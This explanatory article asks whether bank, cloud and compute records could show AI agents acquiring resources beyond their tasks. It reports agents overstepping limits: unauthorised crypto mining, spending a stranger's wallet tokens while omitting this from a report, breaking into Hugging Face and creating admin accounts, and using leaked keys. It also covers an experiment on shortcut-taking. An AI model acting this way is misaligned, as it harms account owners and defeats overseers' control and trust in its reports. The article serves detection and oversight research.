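# Payment records, cloud accounts and compute usage as outside evidence that an AI agent is acquiring resources

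## What counts as resource acquisition by an AI agent, and which outsiders keep records of it?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as paying, opening accounts or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Most of today's agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that lets it read and change things in other systems. An agent with a web browser and a card number can buy a plane ticket rather than just recommend a flight, as a chatbot would. The airline, a bank and a card network each keep a record of the sale.

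Some researchers worry that an AI agent may acquire money, accounts or computing capacity beyond what its job requires. Much of this would pass through companies that are not involved in running the agent and that keep records for their own reasons. Whether those records could be used to detect such an agent depends first on what counts as acquisition and on which company records what.

### Agents, deployers and a small shop

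"Agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists only systems that work with minimal oversight, break a broad objective such as "make money" into steps, use tools to change their surroundings, and handle vague instructions. Thirty widely used products met these criteria and others for prominence and availability.

AI agents have shifted quickly from reading to acting. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly listed agent tools from November 2024 to February 2026. Over that period, tools that alter something, by editing a file, sending an email or moving cryptocurrency, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. These figures are based on download counts, which cannot show whether an agent ever called the tool. Most of this usage is software work rather than shopping, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing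 area where the stakes may be high.

The deployer is the person or company that sets an agent to work and is accountable for it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, use the word more narrowly, for the firm that operates the AI system and serves it to users. They would call a shop that rents an agent from a software company a user. Here the shop is the deployer, because it decides what the agent is for and pays with its own card.

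Suppose a small shop gives an AI agent the stated task of answering its support mail. The agent's declared limits are what the owner says the task needs: $400 a month, one cloud account (an account with a company that rents out computers over the internet) and two small virtual machines (rented slices of a larger computer).

### Why more is nearly always useful

A bounded goal can be finished and needs only limited means. "Answer the mail that came in on Tuesday" is bounded because extra money is of no use once the last reply is sent. "Make customers as happy as possible" has no end point, and more staff, machines and cash would all help a little.

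Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and included resource acquisition among them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the idea behind this instrumental convergence. Some means serve so many different ends that we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them, even without knowing any particular agent's goals. Money buys most other things, a spare account keeps the work going if somebody closes the first, and extra computing capacity lets an agent run faster, for longer, or in several copies. Bostrom added that acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort where they are hard to get or the agent lacks the technology to use them, a qualification that matters a good deal for today's agents.

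A goal can also sound bounded without being bounded. In a footnote, Bostrom gives the example of an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and always picks the action with the highest expected score. After making them, it is, say, 99% sure that all 32 meet the specification. Another inspection would raise that to 99.9%, and each further one would raise it by less. As long as extra inspections have no downside for the agent and no other action scores better, it keeps inspecting and acquiring whatever the inspections need. An instruction to stop at 95% confidence would remove the reason to check endlessly, but it would not by itself forbid the agent from using far more resources than necessary to reach 95%. So the shop owner's honest description of a modest task does not establish whether the agent's goal limits how much it acquires.

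How much of this argument survives scrutiny? There is a small piece of mathematics that nobody need dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives it in this form: let A be the set of plans open to an agent and B a larger set that contains all of A. If the old plans keep their value and stay available at no extra cost, then

best expected value over B ≥ best expected value over A.

Free extra options cannot make an agent worse off, but they may not help it, and real acquisition is seldom free. A third virtual machine costs money, takes time to set up and might prompt the shop owner to ask questions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers similarly qualified formal support for treating money, energy and computing capacity as things that make an agent more effective at whatever ends it has. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even when an agent's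 desires are picked at random, rational choice leans towards options that leave less to chance. A cash reserve or a backup server might be such an option, depending on what buying it puts at risk.

Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue a resource just because it would help the agent reach its goals, since agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the others for one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own aims, but he says he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. We also can't infer from money's usefulness how much of it an agent would pursue. These are serious problems for the claim that AI systems will seek power to the point of catastrophe, which is Thorstad's target. But the case for examining purchase records can rest on the much weaker claim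 that some agents sometimes take more than their task allows, which experiments can test.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut around it. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of budget, and the agent could ask for an extension or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent had to submit a job for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) before a deadline, and could do so through a privileged account that nobody had assigned to it. Across all tasks and conditions, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut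 would finish the job, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points.

The 5.1% is not a rate of resource acquisition, because several of the tasks concerned resisting shutdown or tampering with other controls, and in two of the eight conditions the rules permitted the shortcut. The scoring method is perhaps more useful here than the number. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged mainly from the state of the system after the agent had finished, including where the credits had gone and which account had submitted the job, and not from the model's written reasoning. A bank or a cloud provider holds roughly that kind of evidence, but it doesn't have the rules the agent was supposed to follow. The researchers could call a transfer unauthorised because they had written the policy that forbade it.

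### Spending, and what is left afterwards

Resource acquisition means gaining money, accounts, credentials or computing capacity that the agent can use later. Every agent uses up resources on its task, but that is not acquisition. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, compares computing power to food because an agent needs some to do anything. A compute bill alone therefore shows little more than that the agent was running.

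A rough test for resource acquisition is whether the agent still has something it can use after the task is over. Prepaid credit meets this test, as do a year's reservation of server capacity, a second cloud account, a balance of cryptocurrency, and an API key, which is a password that lets software use a paid service. The fee for generating a reply to a customer doesn't meet it, and neither does renting a machine by the hour, since the agent can't use the machine once the hour is up.

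Some cases are hard to classify with this test. Cryptocurrency mining looks like pure consumption on a cloud bill, but it can add coins to a wallet that the cloud provider never sees. ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-backed team was training, tried to start mining without being instructed to, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026). Other acquisitions are ordinary prudence or part of the agent's job. Many careful shop owners pay a year ahead for a discount or keep a backup account, and an agent whose stated task is purchasing acquires things all day. Whether an acquisition is suspicious therefore depends on the agent's stated task and declared limits. How far a purchase must exceed them to count as evidence is a separate statistical question.

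### Why anyone would look outside

The deployer is better placed than anyone else to watch its agent, at least when it runs the system itself. According to Chan and colleagues, the firm that operates an agent can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while the provider of a single service sees only the activity that involves that service. Outside records such as bank statements are therefore less complete, but they are useful for other reasons.

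But the deployer also controls what it sees. It writes the agent's instructions, decides which logs to keep and can delete them, sometimes for good reasons such as its customers' privacy. If a deployer claims its agent has limited goals and offers its own logs as proof, outsiders have to trust it. But it cannot edit its bank's ledger or its cloud provider's billing history. The public has little other information. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information to fill 240 safety-related entries about the thirty agents they studied, and found none for 135 of them.

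Outside companies matter even more when people run an agent without going through an AI company. Anyone can download an open model and run it on rented or private hardware, and Chan and colleagues suggest looking to the sellers of computing power and online services in such cases. Large deployments use enough computing power to be noticeable, and agents need outside services to get much done. In the same paper, they propose that a monitoring system could pause an agent after an unusually large transaction until somebody confirms that the user approved it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

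But a purchase is recorded under the customer's name, and here the customer is the shop, not the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they indexed do not tell third parties by default that they are AI systems, and an agent that uses an ordinary browser can look much like a person shopping. A bank may therefore have a complete list of an agent's purchases without knowing that an agent made any of them. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy, are one attempt to solve this problem.

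### Who holds which record

The table shows what each kind of company ordinarily knows. Practice varies between firms and countries.

| Record-keeper | What it usually knows | What it usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer (the bank behind the card) | Who holds the card; the amount, time, seller and seller's line of business for each payment | The items bought; whether a person or software placed the order; spending on other banks' cards |
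| Card network (such as Visa or Mastercard) | Payments on its cards across many banks and sellers | The items bought; the purpose; payments by bank transfer, stablecoin or a rival network |
| Payment processor (handles payments for sellers) | The sellers it serves; the payments they take; often the buyer's device and email address | What the same buyer does at sellers that use another processor |
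| Merchant | The items, the customer account and the delivery details | Where the money came from; what the buyer purchased elsewhere |
| Stablecoin issuer (issues digital tokens pegged to a currency) | Who buys tokens from it or redeems them; on public ledgers, every transfer between addresses | Who controls most of the addresses; what a transfer paid for |
| Cloud provider | The account holder; the machines rented, their type, hours and network traffic | The stated task; as a rule, the content of the work; capacity rented elsewhere |
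| Specialist GPU seller | The customer; the number and type of chips, and for how long | What the chips computed; what else the customer rents |
| Compute marketplace (matches renters with owners of machines) | The renter's account and payments; which machines it took | Often, who the renter really is; what ran on the owner's machine |
| Seller of model access | The volume of use; the text going into and out of the model, if it keeps it | What the agent did with other tools, unless the text mentions it; use of other firms' models |

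Unlike the other outsiders, the seller of model access processes the agent's actual words, but it may keep them only briefly or not at all. Chan and colleagues note that some providers promise certain business customers not to log their text, and that Google's version of the promise allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours.

Banking rules already push banks to look for unusual customers, and proposals for AI agents often use three terms from those rules. Know your customer, or KYC, is the duty to identify a customer, its owners and the purpose of the account, both before and during service. How far this duty applies to the other companies in the table is a legal question. Transaction monitoring is the automated search of payments for patterns that do not fit the customer's profile. A suspicious activity report is a confidential report that a bank sends to a government financial intelligence unit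 about activity the bank cannot explain.

### Two months at the shop

In an ordinary month the shop's agent might spend $50 on its two virtual machines, $260 on access to a language model and $40 on help-desk software, for a total of $350. In December the mail doubles and the model bill rises to $500, which brings the total to $590, well over the declared $400. But the extra money only paid for answering mail, so the agent has acquired nothing that it still holds in January.

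In March, a quiet month, the machines and the help-desk software cost the same as before, and the model bill falls to $200. The agent also opens an account on a compute marketplace and loads it with $90 of prepaid credit. The month's total of $380 is within the spending limit, but the agent now holds an account and a balance that it didn't need for the support mail.

In the card issuer's records, December looks alarming and March looks normal apart from one unfamiliar seller. The cloud provider bills for the same two machines in both months. The marketplace has a new customer who paid $90 and hasn't rented anything yet, which is common for new customers. The company that sells model access may have kept the text in which the agent decided on the purchase, but someone would need a reason to read it. None of these companies knows that the agent was supposed to have only one account, unless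 the owner has told them.

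## Who noticed when AI agents took or used resources without permission?

The shop is invented, but several real AI agents have used chips, accounts or funds without permission. In most of the published cases, somebody noticed odd traffic or a break-in and learned only later that an agent had caused it. Identifying the agent as the cause usually required the deployer's own logs or admission. No bank or card network raised the alarm in any of the published cases.

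### Mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by the team that trained ROME, briefly describes the agent's attempt to mine cryptocurrency. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which inspects traffic to and from a customer's machines, flagged a burst of rule violations on the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach parts of the internal network.

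The team first took this for an ordinary security problem, either a badly configured network or an intruder, since human intruders also mine on servers they have broken into. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had used graphics chips meant for training to mine, and in one case it had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

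The firewall's record showed that something was wrong and roughly what kind of problem it was. The team couldn't tell from it whether the cause was an intruder, a faulty setting or an agent, since all three can produce the same traffic. A bill might have shown even less. The agent mined on chips that the team had already reserved, so a list of machines and hours could have looked normal, although the paper says that the mining pushed up costs.

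It also helped that Alibaba Cloud and the developers belong to the same corporate group. The team had both the firewall alerts and the training logs, and it wanted to find the cause. A cloud company with an unrelated customer would have had only the alerts. If it had passed them on, the customer could have replied in good faith that someone had broken in.

The account gives no dates, amount of computing capacity or sum mined, and it doesn't identify who controlled the wallet that would have received any coins. It also includes none of the agent's reasoning, so readers can't tell whether the mining served a further plan. The paper calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The developers are the only source for all of this. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions from Axios for *This AI agent freed itself and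 started secretly mining crypto* (2026), published in March, about three months after the paper.

### A fee paid from a stranger's wallet

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model used somebody else's test cryptocurrency to complete part of a coding task. The model had been asked to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and deploy smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on Sepolia, a network where developers test their work before using the main Ethereum network. Sepolia's tokens have no market value, but deploying a contract there requires a fee in those tokens. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, which relies on OpenAI's description of the incident, reports that the company had not provided a funded wallet or given the model permission to spend from an account it found by itself.

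After failing to get free test tokens, the model checked 362 addresses whose keys anyone could work out from publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough tokens, and paid the fee from it. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning, in which it considered whether this was ethical and then dismissed the concern on the grounds that the tokens were worthless and "effectively abandoned". The model's final report did not mention the payment.

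OpenAI found the payment on 25 September, 91 days later, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. The company had widened its monitoring that month, and Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts* reports that this included reviewing earlier model activity. The evidence had existed since June, but nobody had looked for it. A seller of model access that keeps its customers' text for only a few days would have had nothing from June left to search in September.

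Anyone could see the payment on the public ledger, but the entry would have looked the same if the wallet's owner had paid. A blockchain accepts a payment if it is signed with the right key, which the agent had. The owner could have noticed the lower balance, but had little reason to check on worthless tokens in an account with a publicly known key. OpenAI withheld the amount, the address and the recovery phrase from its report, and nobody has publicly identified the owner, so outsiders can't easily examine the entry now.

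This was hardly resource acquisition by the test in the previous section, because the agent spent the tokens at once on its task and kept only the contracts it had been told to deploy. But it did run out of what it needed and get more without permission, which is how acquisition might start. If the tokens had been real money, their owner would have had a reason to complain, but the complaint would have contained a wallet address and a transaction, and somebody would still have had to connect them to OpenAI.

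### Borrowed accounts in the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the process, they used other people's accounts and computing capacity.

OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes two such cases outside Hugging Face. From 9 to 13 July, the agents kept files and stolen login details in a user's account at a company the report calls Organization 1. The user's password or key was already exposed on the internet. An agent also took over a container (a sealed-off workspace on a rented computer) belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it to run code and relay requests to other services. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was intact. The responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created inside OpenAI's own systems. These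 accounts come closer to resource acquisition than anything else in the episode because they could outlast the task, but no outside company would have had a record of them.

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. On 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, it announced that an autonomous system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was behind the attack, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI staff to the agents' files at Organization 1, which included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same account at Organization 1. From these three matches,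 the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face's records showed what had happened to Hugging Face, and OpenAI's showed strange behaviour in a test. Identifying the culprit required both sets of records. By OpenAI's account, OpenAI also identified the misuse of customer accounts at Organization 1 and Modal, rather than either of those two doing so. It isn't surprising that Organization 1 missed it, because it would have seen somebody sign in with a real customer's credentials and store some files.

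OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity in its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Such a test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert had a ready explanation that it would not have had in a shop's accounts.

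### What stolen keys show about usage records

When a person uses a stolen API key, the provider receives valid requests on a known customer's account, but more of them than before. An AI agent that overspent on its deployer's key would leave much the same record, so cases of stolen keys can help us estimate how quickly anyone would react.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reported a theft from its own account. In March 2026, attackers found a server that a METR researcher had accidentally left open to the internet and stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. They used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

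Few organisations know more about AI agents than METR, but it did not notice the increase in usage at first, and it gives three reasons. Its evaluations normally use huge volumes of text and produce many spurious errors, so its staff were used to strange figures. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider rejected for exceeding the account's rate limits. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so no invoice arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key at the time. METR eventually recognised that the increase did not come from any of its evaluations, traced it to the researcher's server, and told the AI company.

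METR could compare the usage with a list of the work that was supposed to be going on, but the provider could not. The provider knew how much METR was using, but had no way of knowing whether METR had started a large new evaluation, as it often does.

Theft is easier to notice when a customer normally spends little. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia cites a post by one of three developers in Mexico who normally paid Google about $180 a month for AI services. Somebody used their key on 11 and 12 February and ran up $82,000, around 455 times the usual monthly bill. The thief spent more per day than METR's attackers did, but the greater difference was in the customers' normal usage. At $180 a month almost any serious theft would stand out, whereas METR's usage was large and irregular enough to hide one for three weeks. A fixed alarm at, say, $10,000 a day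 would have caught both thefts, but it would also have gone off during many of METR's legitimate evaluations.

Even a signal that clear helps only if somebody acts on it before the money is spent. The developers' charges built up over two days, and the developers say Google has not offered to reduce them. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* says that some AI providers detect stolen access themselves, sign out the affected users and remove their payment cards to limit the damage. Okta sells login security, so it has an interest in the subject, and it doesn't say how often providers do this or how often they lock out innocent customers. It also mentions one theft that cost an organisation nearly $1 million and another that left a software architect with a $25,000 bill.

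These cases are evidence about the record, not about the motives of AI agents. It is also getting harder to distinguish a human thief from an agent. In May 2026 a second group of attackers, seemingly after money and perhaps access to advanced models, targeted METR and relied heavily on agents to search for weak points. As far as METR can tell, they failed, and it learned that it was a target from a tip. If they had obtained a key, the usage record would have shown a sudden increase, but not whether a person or an agent caused it.

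### Outsiders who traced the machines

In 2026 independent researchers also tried to identify agents without access to anyone's account. They relied mainly on IP addresses, the numbers that tell a website where to send its replies. Public registries list which organisation holds each block of these numbers, so a website owner can often find out which cloud company a visitor's machine belongs to, but the registries don't list who is renting it.

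On 24 May 2026, AI agents began editing a German-language wiki that had received about 20 edits in ten years. By early July they had made some 17,000 edits, using the wiki to swap answers on timed research tasks and to store a small amount of data. Researchers who investigated the case gave as their best guess that the agents had permission to read the web but not to write to it. The wiki's administrator noticed the edits while they were still being made and began deleting pages by hand. The researchers later rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on collusion.wiki in September, about fifteen weeks after the first edit.

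They found that 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, the cloud service. That identified the host. To get from Azure to OpenAI they needed a chain of further evidence:

- Many agents had given themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received visits from addresses that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's page-reading tool.
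- From 21 June, people using addresses registered to OpenAI began to view the pages, and the agents almost stopped writing the next day.
- More than 3,700 differently named agents had worked over six weeks, which would be expensive for anyone outside an AI company.

None of this evidence proves on its own that OpenAI ran the agents. An agent can call itself anything, and many companies rent machines from Azure and run OpenAI's models on them. The researchers accepted that the addresses were consistent with either OpenAI or an outside customer, but argued that the scale of the activity and the visits by OpenAI staff pointed to OpenAI. A day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Microsoft could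 presumably have looked up which customer rented the machines, but it probably had little reason to, because a wiki edit is a tiny web request.

Investigators later matched text and usernames from the wiki with traces on other sites. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, reviewed findings from six investigators or groups. All those Reuters spoke to counted more than ten additional sites. One counted 18 and another 23, but Reuters could not verify each claim. Some of the traces again led to Azure addresses.

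The other investigation started much sooner after the event. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents made thousands of attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, mostly about things like which entrance people use at a zoo. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers published a first account on 4 October, while the agents were still active. The group traced the machines to Tencent Cloud in Hong Kong, and all 17 message inboxes it inspected also led there, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*.

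Most of the attempts failed, and most of the information was public. Some agents used access keys that other people had carelessly published, and one such key, from another company's source code, returned real data. The researchers cannot tell whose account paid for those requests, according to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*. Alibaba should have a record of them under the key owner's account, but they would probably look like a few more map searches by an existing customer, and the owner might never notice the cost.

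When the researchers exchanged messages with the agents, several said they were Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic. After studying how the agents wrote, the researchers thought this unlikely. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* explains that they suspected the agents were repeating instructions borrowed from Anthropic's coding software. At that stage, the evidence that Tencent operated the agents, rather than only hosted them, consisted of addresses, the name of a relay server and anonymous sources. Tencent later confirmed that it operated them. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that the company had been using the agents to evaluate other developers' models, not its own Hunyuan models. Tencent did not name the other developers' models in that statement, and the researchers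 have not identified them either.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the agents or thieves used | Who noticed first, and how | Time until then | What that record did not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Chips reserved for training | Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted the developers | Not published | That an agent caused the traffic |
| Stranger's wallet | Valueless test tokens | OpenAI, from its records of earlier model activity | 91 days | Who owned the wallet |
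| Hugging Face breach | A storage account, a cloud customer's container, new administrator accounts | Hugging Face, from its own systems | Five days at most | Which model and company were responsible |
| German wiki | Storage and a place for messages | The wiki's administrator, from the edits | About four weeks at most | Who ran the agents |
| Tencent Cloud | Another company's map-service key | Volunteers, from traces on public websites | Six days at most | The model; whose account paid |
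| METR's key (human thieves) | About $600,000 of free credits | METR, from its usage figures | About three weeks | Who was using the key |

The quickest discoveries came from people who saw something happening on or to a website. The wallet payment took the longest to discover; it harmed nobody enough to make them complain, and its ledger entry looked ordinary. Six cases are too few to conclude much more, and the sample is biased because it includes only cases that somebody noticed.

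To see how strong this bias could be, suppose that 1,000 agents take resources beyond what their tasks require. A hundred do it noisily, by breaking into systems or setting off firewalls, and 900 do it quietly, by opening a spare account or keeping some prepaid credit. If people discover half of the noisy cases and 1% of the quiet ones, they will know of 50 noisy cases and 9 quiet ones. Noisy cases would make up about 85% of known cases but only 10% of all cases. Nobody knows the true figures, so we cannot infer from published incidents how common acquisition is or what a typical case looks like.

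Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until outsiders wrote about it, and the ROME team could have left the incident out of its paper. Nearly all the agents in these cases were in training or under test at large technology companies, which keep detailed logs and employ people to read them. A small company does neither, and its agent's spare account on a compute marketplace would not set off a firewall alert. "We have no idea how much is out there," Sydney Von Arx, one of the wiki researchers, told Reuters. Investigators may also overcount, since a few of the traces they attribute to agents could turn out to be something else.

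The sample contains especially little evidence about payments. The agents in the table used chips that somebody had already reserved, worthless tokens, and other people's accounts and websites. As far as the published reports show, none of them bought anything with a bank card, so no bank had a suspicious purchase to notice. The lack of a case in which a bank caught an agent is therefore very weak evidence about whether a bank could.

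## When does spending beyond a stated task count as evidence?

Suppose the shop's agent spends $350 in an ordinary month and $1,200 in the next, when the owner has declared a limit of $400. The larger bill is evidence of resource acquisition only if an agent that is acquiring resources would be more likely to spend that much than one that is just answering mail. Many harmless things can also triple an agent's bill.

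### Ratios and growth rates

Somebody with access to enough records could measure four quantities: the money the agent spends in a month, the accounts it opens, the computing capacity it holds, and any balances or reservations that outlast the task. The obvious comparison is with the declared limits:

excess ratio = observed amount ÷ declared limit

The excess ratio for the $1,200 month was 3. In March, when the agent loaded $90 of credit onto a compute marketplace, the ratio for spending was 0.95 ($380 against $400), but the ratio for accounts was 2 because the owner had declared one account and the agent had two.

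We can't express a leftover balance as a multiple of the declared amount, because the owner declared no leftover. A more useful measure is how long the balance would keep the agent running. At $350 a month, $90 would last about eight days.

The growth rate compares the agent with its own past:

growth rate = (this month − last month) ÷ last month

Going from $350 to $1,200 is growth of 243%. An agent whose spending grew by 23% a month would reach about the same bill after six months without a sharp rise in any single month, though its excess ratio would pass 1 in the first month. But if a cautious owner had declared a limit of $2,000, the jump to $1,200 would give an excess ratio of 0.6, and only the growth rate would stand out.

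### The likelihood ratio

Call an agent "acquiring" if it gathers resources beyond what its task needs, and "bounded" if it uses only what the task needs. The likelihood ratio compares how strongly each possibility would lead us to expect what we have observed:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | agent acquiring) ÷ P(observation | agent bounded)

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". A ratio of 1 means the observation is useless for telling the two apart. Otherwise it changes the odds that the agent is acquiring:

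odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Nobody has published these probabilities for shops like ours, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 10% of acquiring agents and 2% of bounded agents would reach three times their limit, or $1,200, in a given month. The likelihood ratio is then 5. If one such agent in 10,000 is acquiring to begin with, a $1,200 bill raises the probability that an agent is acquiring to about one in 2,000, which is still very low.

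An agent hoarding computing capacity would run up a large bill, but how strongly a large bill suggests hoarding also depends on how often bounded agents run one up. Most of the difficulty is in estimating how often they do, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

### Innocent ways to spend $1,200

The shop may have more customers, or the agent may be stuck in a retry loop, repeating a failing request and paying each time. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from public fault reports across 21 sets of agent-building software. Khan warns that the collection can't show how common overruns are, because it includes only cases where one happened. But it does show that unrelated developers keep running into the problem, and that one loop can cost thousands of dollars before anybody notices.

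A person may also have switched the agent to a more expensive product. Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*, a guide for its cloud customers, gives an example in which the cost of a group of resources rises from $4.56 to $30.22 a day because a more expensive network gateway has replaced a cheaper one. This increase is larger than the shop's, but harmless. The billing data shows which item changed but not why, so the guide's next step is to find whoever made the change, using audit logs, ownership labels and access permissions.

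Finally, somebody may have stolen the agent's key, as happened to METR.

| Explanation | What the bill might look like | Further record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| More customers | Model use rises roughly in step with the mail | The number of support messages, from the help-desk software |
| Retry loop | A burst of nearly identical requests, often with errors | The request log |
| Costlier model or setting | The cost of each request jumps and stays high | Charges broken down by model; a log of who changed the setting |
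| Theft by outsiders | Unfamiliar models, hours or locations | Key use by IP address, compared with the agent's own log |
| Prudent prepayment | One large payment, then smaller bills | The owner's approval; later use of the credit on the task |

An explanation also has to account for the full bill. If the mail doubled and model costs doubled with it, the shop's total would be about $610, which leaves $590 of the $1,200 unexplained. It also matters who made the change that raised the bill. If the log shows that the agent itself picked the more expensive model, the owner still has to find out whether the mail required it.

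No company in the earlier table of record-keepers holds all these records, and even within one firm, different people look after them. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from Forcepoint, which sells data security, that runaway agent costs are hard to detect because they can arise without an attacker. "Security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards," wrote Jyotika Singh, a security researcher, and finance departments rarely look at how an agent works.

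### How much the cost of the same work varies

Several research groups have measured how much an agent's costs vary on the same task. They mostly count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that providers charge for.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software repair tasks. The most expensive run of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that the most expensive of ten repeated runs used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also found large differences between repeated runs. The differences were larger on general research tasks than on simulated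 customer service, which is closer to the shop's work.

This probably doesn't excuse the $1,200, because a month's bill adds up many small jobs. Suppose the agent answers 1,000 messages a month and the cost of each varies independently by about 30% around the average. The cheap and expensive messages mostly cancel out, so the monthly total varies by only about 1% (30% divided by the square root of 1,000). Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain a tripled bill, though it could if the agent did only three huge jobs a month.

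Changes that affect every job don't cancel out. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) had one model, Kimi K3, fix five software bugs in a total of 2,700 runs, while varying the instructions and how hard the model was set to think. Reducing a full task description to a bare outline raised costs by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one of the bugs. Moving the thinking setting from low to maximum raised the average cost of a run from about 12 cents to 56 cents. If the shop's $260 model bill rose by the same proportion, the month's total would be more than $1,300.

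An owner might not know that the thinking setting had changed. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), models differ in what they do when a customer leaves this setting blank, even models from the same company. Customers also pay for the reasoning a model does before its visible answer, so a shop that switches to a model with a similar list price could get a quite different bill.

Token use also depends on the model and the software around it. On the same tasks, Bai and colleagues found that two of the models they tested used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compared agents that search code for security flaws and found that average use ranged from about 1 million tokens per task in one configuration to 14.5 million in another.

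Much of this consumption achieves nothing, but that doesn't make it acquisition. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found that a model performed about as well when they cut 41–46% of its reasoning while it was working. They also found that waste depended more on the task and the agent's settings than on the model. An agent that does nearly twice as much reasoning as it needs runs up a larger bill but has no extra resources afterwards.

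Costs that vary this much are hard to forecast, which makes a declared limit less reliable. The agents that Bai and colleagues tested systematically underestimated their own token use, so an honest owner who asks the agent what it will need is likely to declare too little. Trial runs improve the forecast. In Smékal's experiment, forecasts for an unfamiliar bug were typically off by 161% without a trial run and by 36% after a single run costing 11 cents. An allowance of 1.9 times the forecast then covered the true average cost in 90% of the settings. By that standard, the shop owner's margin of $50 on $350 was too small. An allowance of 1.9 times $350, or $665, would have covered December's $590 but not $1,200. However, Smékal's five tasks were all software bugs, so a year of the shop's own bills would be a better guide.

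### What commercial cost alarms compare

Cloud companies already sell or give away tools that flag unusual bills. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing cloud costs, defines a cost anomaly as an unpredicted increase larger than past spending patterns would suggest, and the large providers follow the same idea:

- AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, compares the latest 24 hours of spending with the equivalent periods on previous days. AWS needs at least ten days of history, and by default it sends an alert only if spending is both 40% and $100 above what it expected.
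- Microsoft forecasts each day's total usage from the previous 60 days and flags a day that falls outside the expected range.
- Google Cloud estimates a normal daily cost for each AI service from the project's own history, allowing for seasonal patterns, as Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, explains.

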